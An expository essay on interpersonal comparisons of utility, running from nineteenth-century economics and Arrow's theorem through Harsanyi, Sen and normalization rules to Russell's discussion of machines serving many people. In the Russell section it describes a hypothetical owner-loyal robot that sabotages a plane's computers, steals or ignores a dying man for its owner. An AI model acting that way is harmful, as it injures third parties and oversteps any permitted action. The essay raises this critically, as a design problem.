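# Interpersonal utility comparison as an obstacle to aligning AI with many people

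## How economists came to reject comparisons of utility, 1871 to 1951

An interpersonal comparison of utility is a judgement that one person's gain, or level of well-being, is larger than, smaller than or equal to another's. People make these judgements constantly, as when they support a tax that costs one group and helps another. A machine that acts for two people has to make them too. If Alice and Bob want different things, a machine built to do the most good for the pair needs to know whose gain is larger, and their choices alone don't show this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the problem for AI researchers in *Human Compatible* (2019). Economists had been arguing over it since the 1870s, and by 1951 much of the profession was trying to do without such comparisons.

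### Utility and its missing unit

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Any numbers in the right order are enough to represent that ranking. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, must also represent the person's choices between gambles. The utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the person picks the gamble with the higher average.

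Alice and Bob are comparing three options, X, Y and Z. Alice likes X best and Z least, and she is indifferent between getting Y for certain and tossing a coin for X or Z. If X counts as 1 and Z as 0, the coin toss averages 0.5, so Y is worth 0.5 to her. Bob likes Z best and X least, and he is indifferent between Y and a gamble with a 60% chance of Z and a 40% chance of X. If Z counts as 1 and X as 0, Y is worth 0.6 to him.

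The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If all of Alice's numbers are multiplied by a positive *a* and increased by a constant *b*, a gamble that averaged *E* now averages *aE* + *b*, because the probabilities sum to 1. Whichever gamble had the higher average still has it, so Alice's choices stay the same. Her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is therefore fixed except for its zero and its unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Bob's scale has its own zero and unit, and nothing in his choices or hers determines how to convert one scale to the other.

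Adding the two people's numbers gives 1 for X, 1.1 for Y and 1 for Z, so Y wins. Moving the zero on Alice's scale would not change the ranking, since it would shift all three sums equally. Changing her unit can change the winner. If her numbers are multiplied by *a*, the sums become *a* for X, 0.5*a* + 0.6 for Y, and 1 for Z.

| Alice's multiplier *a* | X | Y | Z | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
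| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1 | Z |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | Y |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 | X |

Z wins if *a* is below 0.8, Y wins between 0.8 and 1.2, and X wins above 1.2. More data would not help, because even an observer who had recorded every choice Alice ever made, gambles included, would know her 0.5 exactly but nothing about *a*.

### Summed happiness and inscrutable minds

The utilitarians had proposed to do this addition. Jeremy Bentham's method was to sum the pleasures an act brings a person, subtract the pains, do the same for everybody affected and total the results. Bentham had doubts about the last step. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore 2009) quotes him comparing the addition of one man's happiness to another's with adding "20 apples to 20 pears". In 1881 Francis Edgeworth nevertheless proposed a unit, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and counted it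 as equal for everyone. According to Ackerman (2022), the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell thought that comparisons of utility supplied the material basis for the idea of justice.

In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871, revised in 1879), William Stanley Jevons argued that a person's choice between two pleasures shows which is greater for that person, but he could find no way to compare pleasures between people. One person might feel everything a thousand times as strongly as another, and nobody would ever discover the difference. "Every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind," he concluded. His example matches the table above with *a* set to 1,000, and he stated it some seventy years before von Neumann and Morgenstern.

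Jevons added that economics did not need the comparison. A buyer weighs her own motives against each other and never against the seller's, so a theory of exchange needs only to consider each person separately. He was right about exchange. But in the same chapter he accepted the utilitarian standard, which judges right and wrong by the effect on the happiness of mankind, and he said the object of economics was to maximise happiness. Applying that standard to a policy with winners and losers requires the comparison he had just said could not be made.

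Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto developed the approach further in the 1890s and 1900s. Ackerman recounts how they and their allies showed that the technical theory of consumer behaviour works without measuring utility or comparing it between people. This made comparisons seem unnecessary for a science of markets, but it did not show that they were impossible.

### Robbins draws a line around science

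The dispute became a public quarrel when Lionel Robbins, professor of economics at the London School of Economics, attacked a popular argument for taxing the rich. According to this argument, the more of anything people have, the less they value another unit, so another pound matters less to a rich man than to a poor one. Moving pounds from rich to poor therefore raises total utility, provided that production does not suffer. Arthur Cecil Pigou had given this reasoning its standard form in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) estimated that most English economists took its conclusions as axiomatic. He thought the conclusions had no scientific basis, because the law of diminishing utility compares a man's hundredth pound only with his own tenth, not with somebody else's.

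Robbins supported this by contrasting two disagreements. If two observers disagree over whether A prefers one good to another at given prices, they can ask A or watch him choose between the goods. If they disagree over whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking will not settle it, because A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction and neither can look into the other's mind. A test of their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". If a visitor from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one, Robbins thought, we could call the view hateful but could not refute it. Democracies assume that people in similar circumstances have equal capacities for satisfaction. Robbins accepted this assumption as a convenience or a moral commitment, and objected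 only to presenting it as a finding.

The argument against using evidence from choices is hard to answer, for the reason shown in the table. Robbins dismissed other kinds of evidence much more briefly, and his critics noticed. Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* collects their replies. Terence Hutchison pointed out in 1938 that a comparison could be defined by people's observable reactions to stimuli and then tested like anything else, though somebody would still have to decide that equal reactions mean equal satisfaction. Roy Harrod conceded that comparisons are vague, but said that most of economics outside a limited field is vague too, and that an economist who gave up comparisons would be "completely stultified" as an adviser.

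Robbins's reply to Harrod, also from 1938, was milder than his reputation. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* was meant to show that the practical implications of their differences were "very slender". Robbins described his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and found it morally revolting, in most cases, for political calculations not to treat people as if they were equal. He agreed with his opponents that economists should make such assumptions and work out the consequences, but he wanted them to state the premise, that *if* people have equal capacity for satisfaction, *then* the transfer raises social welfare. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* cites these passages against the philosopher Hilary Putnam's later claim that Robbins had persuaded economists that comparisons are "meaningless". The correction carries some weight because it comes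 from an institute whose own school of economics does reject comparisons. Still, Putnam's reading is understandable, since Robbins had written in the *Essay* that there is "no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people". On the view he defended in 1938, somebody has to make an ethical choice about Alice's multiplier.

### The retreat to Pareto

Younger economists around Robbins accepted his point about comparisons but still hoped to give scientific advice. They fell back on a criterion named after Pareto, under which a change is an improvement if at least one person gains and nobody loses. The criterion requires only each person's own ranking, so it can be applied without a common unit of utility.

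The criterion settles few choices. Add to the example a fourth option, W, worth 0.4 to Alice and 0.5 to Bob. Both prefer Y to W, so the criterion rules out W. But it cannot rank X, Y and Z, the options Alice and Bob disagree about, because every move among them makes one of the two worse off. Kenneth Arrow made the same complaint about policy in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). Abolishing a tax on one commodity, with suitable redistribution, could benefit everybody. But many different redistributions would achieve that, each with different people gaining most, and society must pick one before it can act. Arrow also saw no reason to confine society to changes that harm nobody, unless one thinks the status quo has some ethical claim to begin with.

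In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to extend the criterion. Under their test, a policy passes if the gainers could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Scarantino describes how this failed. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal could both pass the test, so an adviser would have to recommend both. Ian Little objected in 1950 that recommending a policy because compensation is possible is already a value judgement, one that uncompensated losers may well not share.

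### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any procedure could do better, and published the result in the 1950 article and in his book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). He started from the ban on comparisons. He assumed that utility cannot be measured in any sense relevant to welfare economics, so a person's ranking of the options fully describes their tastes. In the book he wrote that interpersonal comparison of utility has no meaning. In his view, behaviour gives evidence of rankings, and anything beyond rankings brings in value judgements on which people differ.

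He began with an old puzzle about majority voting. Three voters choose between disarmament (A), cold war (B) and hot war (C).

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C. A consistent society would then prefer A to C, but voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each voter's preferences are consistent.

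Arrow wanted a rule that takes in everybody's rankings and gives back one social ranking, complete and free of such circles. He asked it to meet five conditions:

- It works for a wide range of combinations of individual rankings.
- If an option rises in some people's rankings and falls in nobody's, it does not lose ground in the social ranking.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
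- No social preference is fixed in advance, whatever people want.
- There is no dictator, a person whose every strict preference becomes society's regardless of the others.

Independence is the condition that people dispute, and Arrow defended it with the example of an election in which a candidate dies after voters have submitted their full rankings. He argued that the officials should strike out the dead candidate's name and count the remaining rankings as usual. Many clubs use a rule that fails this test, now known as the Borda count. Each ballot gives candidates more points for higher places, and the candidate with the most points wins. In Arrow's example there are four candidates, and first, second, third and fourth place earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Two voters rank them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w* and a third ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*, so *x* wins with 10 points to 8 for *z*. If *y*, whom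 all three voters rank below *x*, is removed and the remaining candidates are scored 3, 2 and 1, *x* and *z* tie at 7.

By the theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options. Arrow's proof for two voters starts from the second, third and fourth conditions, which together imply that society prefers one option to another whenever both voters do. Suppose that the voters disagree about A and B and that society sides with voter 1, who prefers A. Let voter 1 rank the options A, B, C and voter 2 rank them B, C, A. Society puts A above B by supposition and B above C because both voters do, so it must put A above C, although voter 2 prefers C to A. By independence, voter 1 then wins every disagreement over A and C, wherever the voters rank B. Repeating the argument for the other pairs shows that voter 1 is a dictator.

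So society can side with neither voter when they disagree, and must be indifferent. But indifference is also impossible. Suppose voter 1 ranks the options A, B, C and voter 2 ranks them C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, so society does too. They disagree about B and C, so society is indifferent between those and must therefore prefer A to C. But the voters also disagree about A and C, so society must be indifferent between them. This contradiction completes the proof, and the result holds for any larger number of voters.

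Arrow's theorem assumes that utilities cannot be compared, so it cannot prove that such comparisons are meaningless. The assumption enters in two ways. First, the rule for combining preferences receives only rankings, so it has no information about how strongly anyone feels. Second, independence blocks the obvious way of inferring strength of feeling, which is to use a third option. A scaling rule does this when it sets each person's zero and unit so that utilities can be added, for example by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. That rule produced the original numbers for Alice and Bob, with Y beating X by 1.1 to 1. Without Z, Y becomes Alice's worst outcome and falls to 0, while it becomes Bob's best and rises to 1, so X and Y tie at 1 each. The result changes even though neither person has changed their mind about X and Y, because Z had determined how Alice's utilities were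 scaled relative to Bob's.

Arrow thought it right to ignore such information, at least for options that nobody can have. If a community has shared out bread and wine fairly and all the wine is then destroyed, he saw no case for giving the wine-lovers extra bread. He admitted that this was a value judgement. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, notes that social choice theorists now usually describe two separate ways out of the theorem, comparing utilities or relaxing independence. The scaling rule supports his argument that the two are closer than they look because relaxing independence allows some interpersonal comparisons that the full condition rules out.

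Amartya Sen later proved that the impossibility remains if the rule receives von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities instead of rankings, as long as each person's zero and unit can be set independently. If someone fixes Alice's multiplier so that she and Bob share a common unit, adding their utilities gives a complete ranking with no cycles and no dictator, and the comparison of X with Y no longer depends on Z. Arrow restated his theorem as a conditional, saying that if we exclude interpersonal comparisons, the only satisfactory methods that work for a wide range of rankings are imposed or dictatorial. He continued to exclude such comparisons and tried to avoid the impossibility by considering societies whose members hold similar enough values. John Harsanyi, from 1953, and Sen, from 1970, allowed interpersonal comparisons.

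## Theories that brought comparisons back, from 1953

John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-born economist, thought that Robbins and his followers had greatly exaggerated the difficulty. His example in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) is a man with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who asks which of his friends would enjoy it most. He may be wrong, but that doesn't make his judgement meaningless. In 1953 and 1955 Harsanyi gave two arguments that a society should rank its options by adding up its members' utilities.

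### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's first argument identifies moral judgements with the preferences of an impartial observer. The observer has an equal chance of becoming any member of society, and would take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, spell out two further assumptions. The observer chooses between gambles as von Neumann and Morgenstern require, and an observer who was certain to become Alice would rank every option and gamble as Alice does.

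In the case of Alice and Bob, each option is then a coin toss for the observer. If society picks X, the observer has a 50% chance of being Alice with her favourite option and a 50% chance of being Bob with his least favourite. The observer's utilities for life as Alice must match Alice's choices between gambles, so they are Alice's own utilities with some choice of zero point and positive multiplier. The same holds for Bob. Averaging the observer's utilities for the two lives gives a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities, and Harsanyi concluded that a moral observer ranks options by the average utility of everyone in society.

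But the choice still depends on the multiplier. To choose between X and Z, the observer has to judge whether Alice's gain from X is larger than Bob's gain from Z, and is indifferent only if Alice's multiplier is 1. Impartiality doesn't supply this number, but Harsanyi thought psychology could. People's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience, so in principle a single function could give anyone's utility in any position once these facts were known. He admitted that our estimates of this function are poor. An outsider might never find out, for example, whether admirers of some esoteric abstract art enjoy it enormously or deceive themselves.

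Harsanyi's argument answers doubts about other minds better than it solves the problem of units. A rival function that doubled the utility of everyone with Alice's upbringing would predict the same choices, so psychologists could not reject it by observing choices. Harsanyi needs some other evidence of satisfaction, and a reason to think that evidence means the same thing in different people.

### The aggregation theorem

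Harsanyi's second argument does without the observer. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- So do society's preferences.
- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does society, and if someone also strictly prefers it, society does too.

It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights. Harsanyi's original version, as Mongin (1994) states it, used a weaker third premise, that society is indifferent whenever everybody is. That version also gives a weighted sum, but some weights could be zero or negative.

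Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the result with two coin tosses. In the first, heads benefits both Alice and Bob, and tails benefits neither. In the second, heads benefits only Alice, and tails benefits only Bob. Each of them has a 50% chance of benefiting either way, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and society must be too. Let society's utility be 0 when neither benefits. Because society values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, its utility for benefiting both must equal the sum of its utilities for benefiting Alice alone and Bob alone.

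The weights come from a similar step. Suppose Alice's benefit is worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 for no benefit to 1 for her best outcome, so she is indifferent between this benefit and a 50% chance of her best outcome. If Bob is unaffected, society is indifferent too, so the benefit has half the social utility of Alice's best outcome. The social utility of her best outcome is Alice's weight. This sketch assumes that Alice's and Bob's benefits can occur separately, which Harsanyi made explicit only in 1992. Other proofs avoid the assumption, but they need more algebra and may not give unique weights.

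Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the second premise, which applies these conditions to society, and the example shows why one might. With equal weights, X and Z tie at 1, so tossing a coin between them also scores 1, although many people would find the toss fairer than giving one person their way. The theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities.

Even if we accept the premises, the weights have no meaning apart from the units. Multiplying Alice's utilities by *k* and dividing her weight by *k* leaves every social comparison unchanged. In the original example, equal weights select Y. If an analyst doubles Alice's numbers and halves her weight, the weights of ½ and 1 still select Y. A colleague who uses equal weights with the doubled numbers will select X, though both analysts can claim to count Alice and Bob equally.

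For this reason, Greaves accepts in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Harsanyi proved at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk remove the weights by adding the premise that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Together with Harsanyi's theorem, this premise gives everyone the same utility function of well-being, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking of outcomes. But to apply the premise, we must already know when two people are equally well off.

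### Do the numbers measure well-being?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe choices under risk, so their sum need not be a sum of well-being. Alice's utility of 0.5 for Y, for instance, came from her attitude to a coin toss. If she is cautious and her utility is the square root of her well-being, Y gives her a well-being of only 0.25. If Bob's utility equals his well-being, Y has the lowest total well-being, 0.85 against 1 for X or Z, even though it has the highest total utility.

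Harsanyi replied that if Sen accepted that policy should maximise a weighted sum of these utilities, then refusing to call them welfare was a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare this with calling one box twice the size of another, which could refer to its sides, its faces or its volume. Harsanyi could choose a meaning based on gambles, but there are others, such as how many years in one state of health are worth a year in a better one, or Edgeworth's count of barely noticeable increases in pleasure.

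This defence concerns the spacing of one person's scale and sets aside comparisons between people. I therefore find no way to get Alice's multiplier from it, and Greaves doesn't claim there is one.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome argued that we compare people's well-being by judging how much weight their gains and losses should get. On his account, deciding that Alice's gain from replacing Z with X should count for more than Bob's loss is also deciding that her gain is larger. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk instead agree with Jacob Nebel, who argued in 2022 that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies comparisons of well-being. Broome's account gives the multiplier a meaning, but a planner who accepts it can no longer defend choosing X by pointing out that Alice gains more, because that only restates the judgement that her gain should count for more.

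### Escaping Arrow's result

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen kept most of Arrow's framework but let the social ranking depend on utility numbers, and he specified which parts of those numbers carried information. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977) and Kevin Roberts (1980) worked out which rules this allowed. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, restate the results for engineers who design automated systems for sharing scarce resources such as road space and electricity.

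If gains are comparable, everyone's utility has the same unit, though each person may have a different zero. Arrow-style conditions then permit weighted sums, and treating people alike makes the weights equal. If only levels are comparable, we can tell who is worse off but not by how much. The permitted rules then rank outcomes by the utility of the person at one fixed position, such as the worst-off, the median or the best-off. Adding a condition favouring transfers from better-off to worse-off people leaves only the rule that helps the worst-off first. John Rawls defended a version of that rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), although he measured disadvantage by people's share of goods such as rights, opportunities and income rather than by their utility.

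Alice and Bob's numbers show why the two rules need different information. At first, Y wins under both because it has the highest sum and leaves nobody below 0.5. Adding 1 to all of Bob's numbers raises every sum equally, so Y still has the highest. But X now leaves both people at 1, while Y leaves Alice at 0.5, so X becomes best for the worst-off. Squaring everyone's original numbers instead preserves the order of levels, so Y remains best for the worst-off, but its sum drops to 0.61 while the sums for X and Z stay at 1.

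Sen and his successors thus showed what a planner could do with a comparison. They took the comparison itself as given.

### Setting the scale by formula

A scaling rule compares people's utilities mechanically. The most familiar one assigns each person 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best, then adds up the scores for each option. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes this method, known as relative utilitarianism, and several attempts to justify it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that no other comparison is possible if utility represents only the strength of preferences. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) adds a practical argument, which is that the rule stops people from gaining influence by reporting enormous numbers.

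But an option can affect the scale even if it has no chance of winning. The fourth option from the earlier example, W, was worth 0.4 to Alice and 0.5 to Bob, which left both ranges unchanged. Suppose W drops to −1 for Alice and 0 for Bob. Alice's range doubles, and the rule must scale it back to 1.

| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice before rescaling | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Alice after rescaling | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
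| Bob | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum after rescaling | 1 | 1.35 | 1.5 | 0 |

The winner moves from Y to Z, even though both people prefer Y and Z to W and neither has changed their mind about the other three options. Alice loses influence because she dislikes W even more than Z. She could get Y back by pretending that W is no worse for her than Z. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that, in general, a scaling rule that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator can be neither immune to lying nor independent of irrelevant alternatives.

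The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's gains instead of adding them, which avoids the choice of unit. Doubling Alice's numbers doubles every product, so the ranking stays the same. But gains have to be measured from some benchmark, and Hall and colleagues explain that the rule escapes dictatorship by letting this one extra option affect the ranking. Measuring from each person's worst option among X, Y and Z gives products of 0, 0.3 and 0, so Y wins. Measuring from the worsened W gives 0, 0.9 and 1, so Z wins.

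Sen objected in 1970 that the 0–1 rule was also arbitrary. An equally symmetric rule would set each person's worst option at 0 and make each person's utilities for all the options total 1. Under that rule, X beats Z in the original example by about 0.67 to 0.63 instead of tying with it.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* looks for a less arbitrary rule. It deals mostly with a problem of the same mathematical form, which is how a person unsure which moral theory is right should scale the theories to give each an "equal say". The 0–1 rule does badly because it uses only each theory's highest and lowest values. A theory that sorts everything into very good and very bad has its full range at stake in most decisions, while one that reserves its extremes for rare catastrophes and triumphs has little at stake in ordinary ones. The paper tentatively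 favours giving every theory the same variance, a measure of how far its values spread around their average. A theory indifferent between all options has no influence, and equal variance puts every theory the same distance from indifference.

The paper also recommends setting the scale across all the choices a person might face, not separately for each menu. This prevents the scale from changing whenever an option such as W appears, and it allows a decision to matter more to one party than another. But the method requires a probability for every possible set of options, which few people could supply.

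Equal variance also has a problem, because it gives a very large say to people who care about only one option. Suppose someone values one option out of *n* at 1 and the rest at 0. The average is 1/*n* and the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is √(*n* − 1)/*n*. Dividing by this puts the favourite √(*n* − 1) standard deviations above the average, which is about 1,000 for a million options. Someone who finds half the options good and the other half equally bad has a gap of only 2 standard deviations between them, so the first person can outvote nearly 500 such people.

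Cederborg applied this to AI in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025). He imagined an AI that knows perfectly what billions of people want, gives their utilities equal variance and maximises the sum. One unusual person cares only that the AI should build one exact successor and put it in control. Ordinary people would consider many possible successors nearly ideal and many nearly terrible, so their utilities have no comparable peak. The AI therefore builds the successor the unusual person wants, even if everyone else considers it the worst possible outcome. By the arithmetic above, that person can outvote eight billion people who each lose 2 standard deviations once there are about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, and the number of possible AI designs is far larger.

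Even if nobody is quite so single-minded, a person who cares equally about one option in every million, and about nothing else, has a peak as high as someone with a single favourite among a million. The peak also depends on how one counts options, and treating thousands of nearly identical designs as one would lower it. Cederborg thinks the danger is much smaller for moral theories, because a person deciding what to do considers far fewer options and seldom believes a theory that favours harming the others. Some people, however, do want to harm other people. The 0–1 rule would cap a single-minded person's gain at 1, the same as anyone else's, so each rule guards against a kind of undue influence that the other allows.

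### Choosing a common unit

In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa remarked that there seemed to be no "outside thing" against which to measure two people's utilities. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define such a thing as a change that can come in any feasible amount, where an amount *t* adds exactly *t* to everyone's utility, wherever they start. An ordinary good would qualify if each extra unit of it always added 1 to everyone's utility. On this definition, utilities are comparable if at least one such common unit exists. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who compares gains in that unit, treats people alike and otherwise keeps to conditions like Arrow's must rank options by the sum of people's utilities.

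The unit for comparing utilities can be a change in probabilities. Alice and Bob both prefer Y for certain to a gamble with a 45% chance of X and a 55% chance of Z. Exchanging the gamble for Y raises Alice's utility from 0.45 to 0.5 and Bob's from 0.55 to 0.6. Each gains 0.05, so if the exchange counts as one unit for each of them, their numbers are already on the same scale. Other exchanges that both would welcome imply other scales.

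| Gamble exchanged for Y | Alice's gain | Bob's gain | Alice's multiplier | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% X, 58% Z | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.25 | Z |
| 45% X, 55% Z | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | Y |
| 48% X, 52% Z | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4 | X |

Caradonna and Raines show that several rival methods differ in the common unit they use. They consider gambles over sums of money, where everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes. Harsanyi's weighted sum uses a fixed shift in probability that everybody likes, and its weights depend on which shift is chosen. Relative utilitarianism uses the shift from the worst prize to the best. The Nash product uses a proportional increase in the chance of every prize above the worst. Adding utilities in that unit means adding logarithms, which ranks gambles in the same order as multiplying the gains. If people's preferences are varied enough, every common unit is one of these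 types or a mixture of them.

This settles part of the old dispute by making comparability a property that a set of utilities can fail to have. If X and Z were the only options, no change in their probabilities could please both Alice and Bob, and their utilities would have no common unit. Some standard methods also fail. In one example, three households face two taxes that raise the same revenue. Adding their losses in a common unit favours one tax, while adding a widely used money measure of welfare, which has no common unit across the households, favours the other. The result also gives Harsanyi some support against the charge that his choice of numbers was arbitrary, since most other ways of stretching von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities leave them without a common unit.

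Caradonna and Raines do not claim that their units measure how satisfied anyone feels, and they say that choosing between valid units requires further economic or moral considerations. All three exchanges in the table are valid, but Alice would want the planner to use the one in the last row, and Bob the one in the first.

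## Russell's account of a machine that serves many people, 2019

Stuart Russell encountered the lack of a common unit for different people's utilities as a problem in designing machines. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences. The machine would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. If it serves only Alice, the unit used for her utilities makes no difference, because doubling them all doesn't change which option she likes best. In chapter 9, Russell asked what the machine should do when it affects more than one person.

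Russell thought differences in values between cultures were the easiest of the difficulties, because a machine has to predict preferences but doesn't have to share them. People often object that these differences are too great for any machine to have the correct values. A robot in a vegetarian household learns not to cook meat there, but it can still cook meat for neighbours who borrow it for a party. In principle, machines could build a separate model for each of eight billion people, and much of what they learned about one person would apply to others. A new robot in the home of a Green Party member in Berkeley could start from what other robots had learned about Green households and correct its guesses later.

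A machine has to trade one person's preferences against another's no matter how well it predicts, even if everybody has the same tastes. For example, if everyone wants to rule the universe, nearly everyone will be disappointed. Russell admitted that the literature on such trade-offs was vast and that he hadn't read most of it.

### Loyalty to one owner

The simplest design serves only the owner. Russell imagines that the owner, Harriet, forgot her anniversary dinner and agreed to meet the secretary-general at about the same time. Her robot arranges a computer malfunction to delay the secretary-general's plane. The robot would count harm to other people as something Harriet wanted to avoid if she cared about them. If she doesn't, her preferences give it no reason not to delay planes or steal money for her.

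Russell thought that making Harriet or the manufacturer legally liable wouldn't solve this, because it would give the robot a reason to avoid detection rather than harm. The robot could also do a lot of damage legally, such as by pushing into queues or by ignoring a man having a heart attack to deliver Harriet's ice cream before it melts. Legislators would have to keep passing laws to close the loopholes that machines found. The problem would be worse if the owner enjoyed other people's suffering. Russell concluded that a machine must give some weight to people who don't own it.

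### One scale for everybody

Russell turned to John Harsanyi's utilitarianism for a way to weigh people's preferences. On this view, what is good for a person is ultimately what that person wants, so AI researchers don't have to decide what human happiness should consist of. Like Harsanyi, Russell proposed disregarding the wish to hurt others. The machine would then maximise the sum of everyone's utilities, which requires putting them all on one scale.

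Russell illustrated the objection of Jevons and Arrow with pinpricks and lollipops. If Alice values a lollipop at +1 and a pinprick at −1, she will give up one lollipop, but no more, to avoid one pinprick. She would make the same choice if the values were +1,000 and −1,000. A robot built to look and act like Alice might also make the same choice, even if it felt nothing.

Other AI researchers had already encountered this problem. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) acknowledges the problem of units but sets it aside. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) concedes that adding people's values has no rigorous basis, but adds them anyway after limiting each person's values to between 0 and 1, and likens this to "one person, one vote". This limit doesn't make the values comparable between people. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) makes the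 same point about a similar requirement that people scale the utilities they report.

Even if utilities could be compared, adding them up might be a bad idea. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a person whose pleasures and pains are many times more intense than anyone else's. Extra resources add more to the total if they go to this person, so a machine that maximises the total would keep taking from everyone else to give to the monster.

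Russell thought it was probably wrong to say that no person is a utility monster, because humans are utility monsters relative to rats and bacteria, which is why public policy pays little attention to those creatures' preferences. He argued that if we accept that different creatures have different scales, different people may have different scales too. The comparison is better evidence of how people treat rats than of what rats feel, since people may neglect rats simply because they aren't human.

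Nozick's utility monster objection also depends on comparisons. According to *the impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a forum summary of an argument by Daniel Hausman, if only the order of a person's preferences carries information, it is meaningless to say that the monster gains more than everyone else. A critic who agrees with Arrow that comparisons are meaningless therefore can't also object that the monster gains too much.

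### Looking for a common scale

Russell suggested several ways to proceed, one of which is to say "Tough luck!" and treat everyone as having the same scale, even if they don't. In an endnote he cites the mathematician John Isbell and gives the example of setting immediate death at 0 and a maximally happy life at 1. These anchors don't depend on the options under discussion, so adding a bad option such as W would not change anyone's scale. The monster's best possible life would also count for no more than anyone else's. But if the rule were applied to rats, it would count a rat's best life as equal to a person's. It also gives great influence to somebody who hardly minds dying but dreads pain, because stretching that person's small gap between death and a happy life to a full unit makes their numbers for pain enormous.

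Another possibility is to measure responses in the brain, such as dopamine levels or the activity of neurons linked to pleasure and pain. Russell argued only that if Alice and Bob both smile and smack their lips over a lollipop, and their chemical and neural responses are nearly identical, it seems odd to insist that one of them enjoys it a thousand or a million times more. This is a good answer to Jevons, whose example used a factor of a thousand. It helps less if Alice's dopamine rises twice as much as Bob's, because a researcher would still need to know how much enjoyment goes with a given rise in each brain.

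*The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* raises a more basic doubt about such measurements. A thermometer can compare Alice's fever with Bob's, but the paper holds that comparing their utility is difficult because they are different subjects, and would remain so even for an observer with access to both minds. The objection is strongest against theories based on preferences, such as Russell's. Alice may want her grandchildren to prosper after her death, and measuring her pleasure would not show how far that wish had come true. Dopamine is therefore better evidence of utility in Bentham's sense, as pleasure, than in Harsanyi's, as the satisfaction of preferences.

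Surveys of well-being have a similar gap. If Alice and Bob both rate their lives at 7 out of 10, they may be equally satisfied, or they may use the numbers differently. Researchers could ask both to rate the brightness of the same lamp, which might show how each uses a ten-point scale. But to compare their satisfaction, researchers would also have to assume that each person uses the scale the same way for lamps as for their life.

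Russell's remaining suggestion was a common currency such as time, which everyone has in roughly equal amounts. A machine could compare lollipops and pinpricks with five more minutes of waiting in an airport departure lounge. Suppose Alice would wait up to 50 minutes to get X instead of Z, and Bob would wait up to 100 minutes to get Z instead of X. If a minute of waiting is equally bad for both, Alice's multiplier is 0.5 and Z wins. If a minute is four times as bad for Alice as for Bob, because he has brought a good book, her multiplier is 2 and X wins. Time would also have to pass the test that Caradonna and Raines set for a common unit. The minute that makes Alice miss her flight would fail it, because that minute is far worse for her than the one before.

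Russell was nevertheless "far less pessimistic than Jevons and Arrow". He suspected that comparisons are meaningful and that people's scales typically don't differ by very large factors. Machines could start with prior beliefs that allow for a wide range of scales and learn more by observing people over time, perhaps with help from neuroscience.

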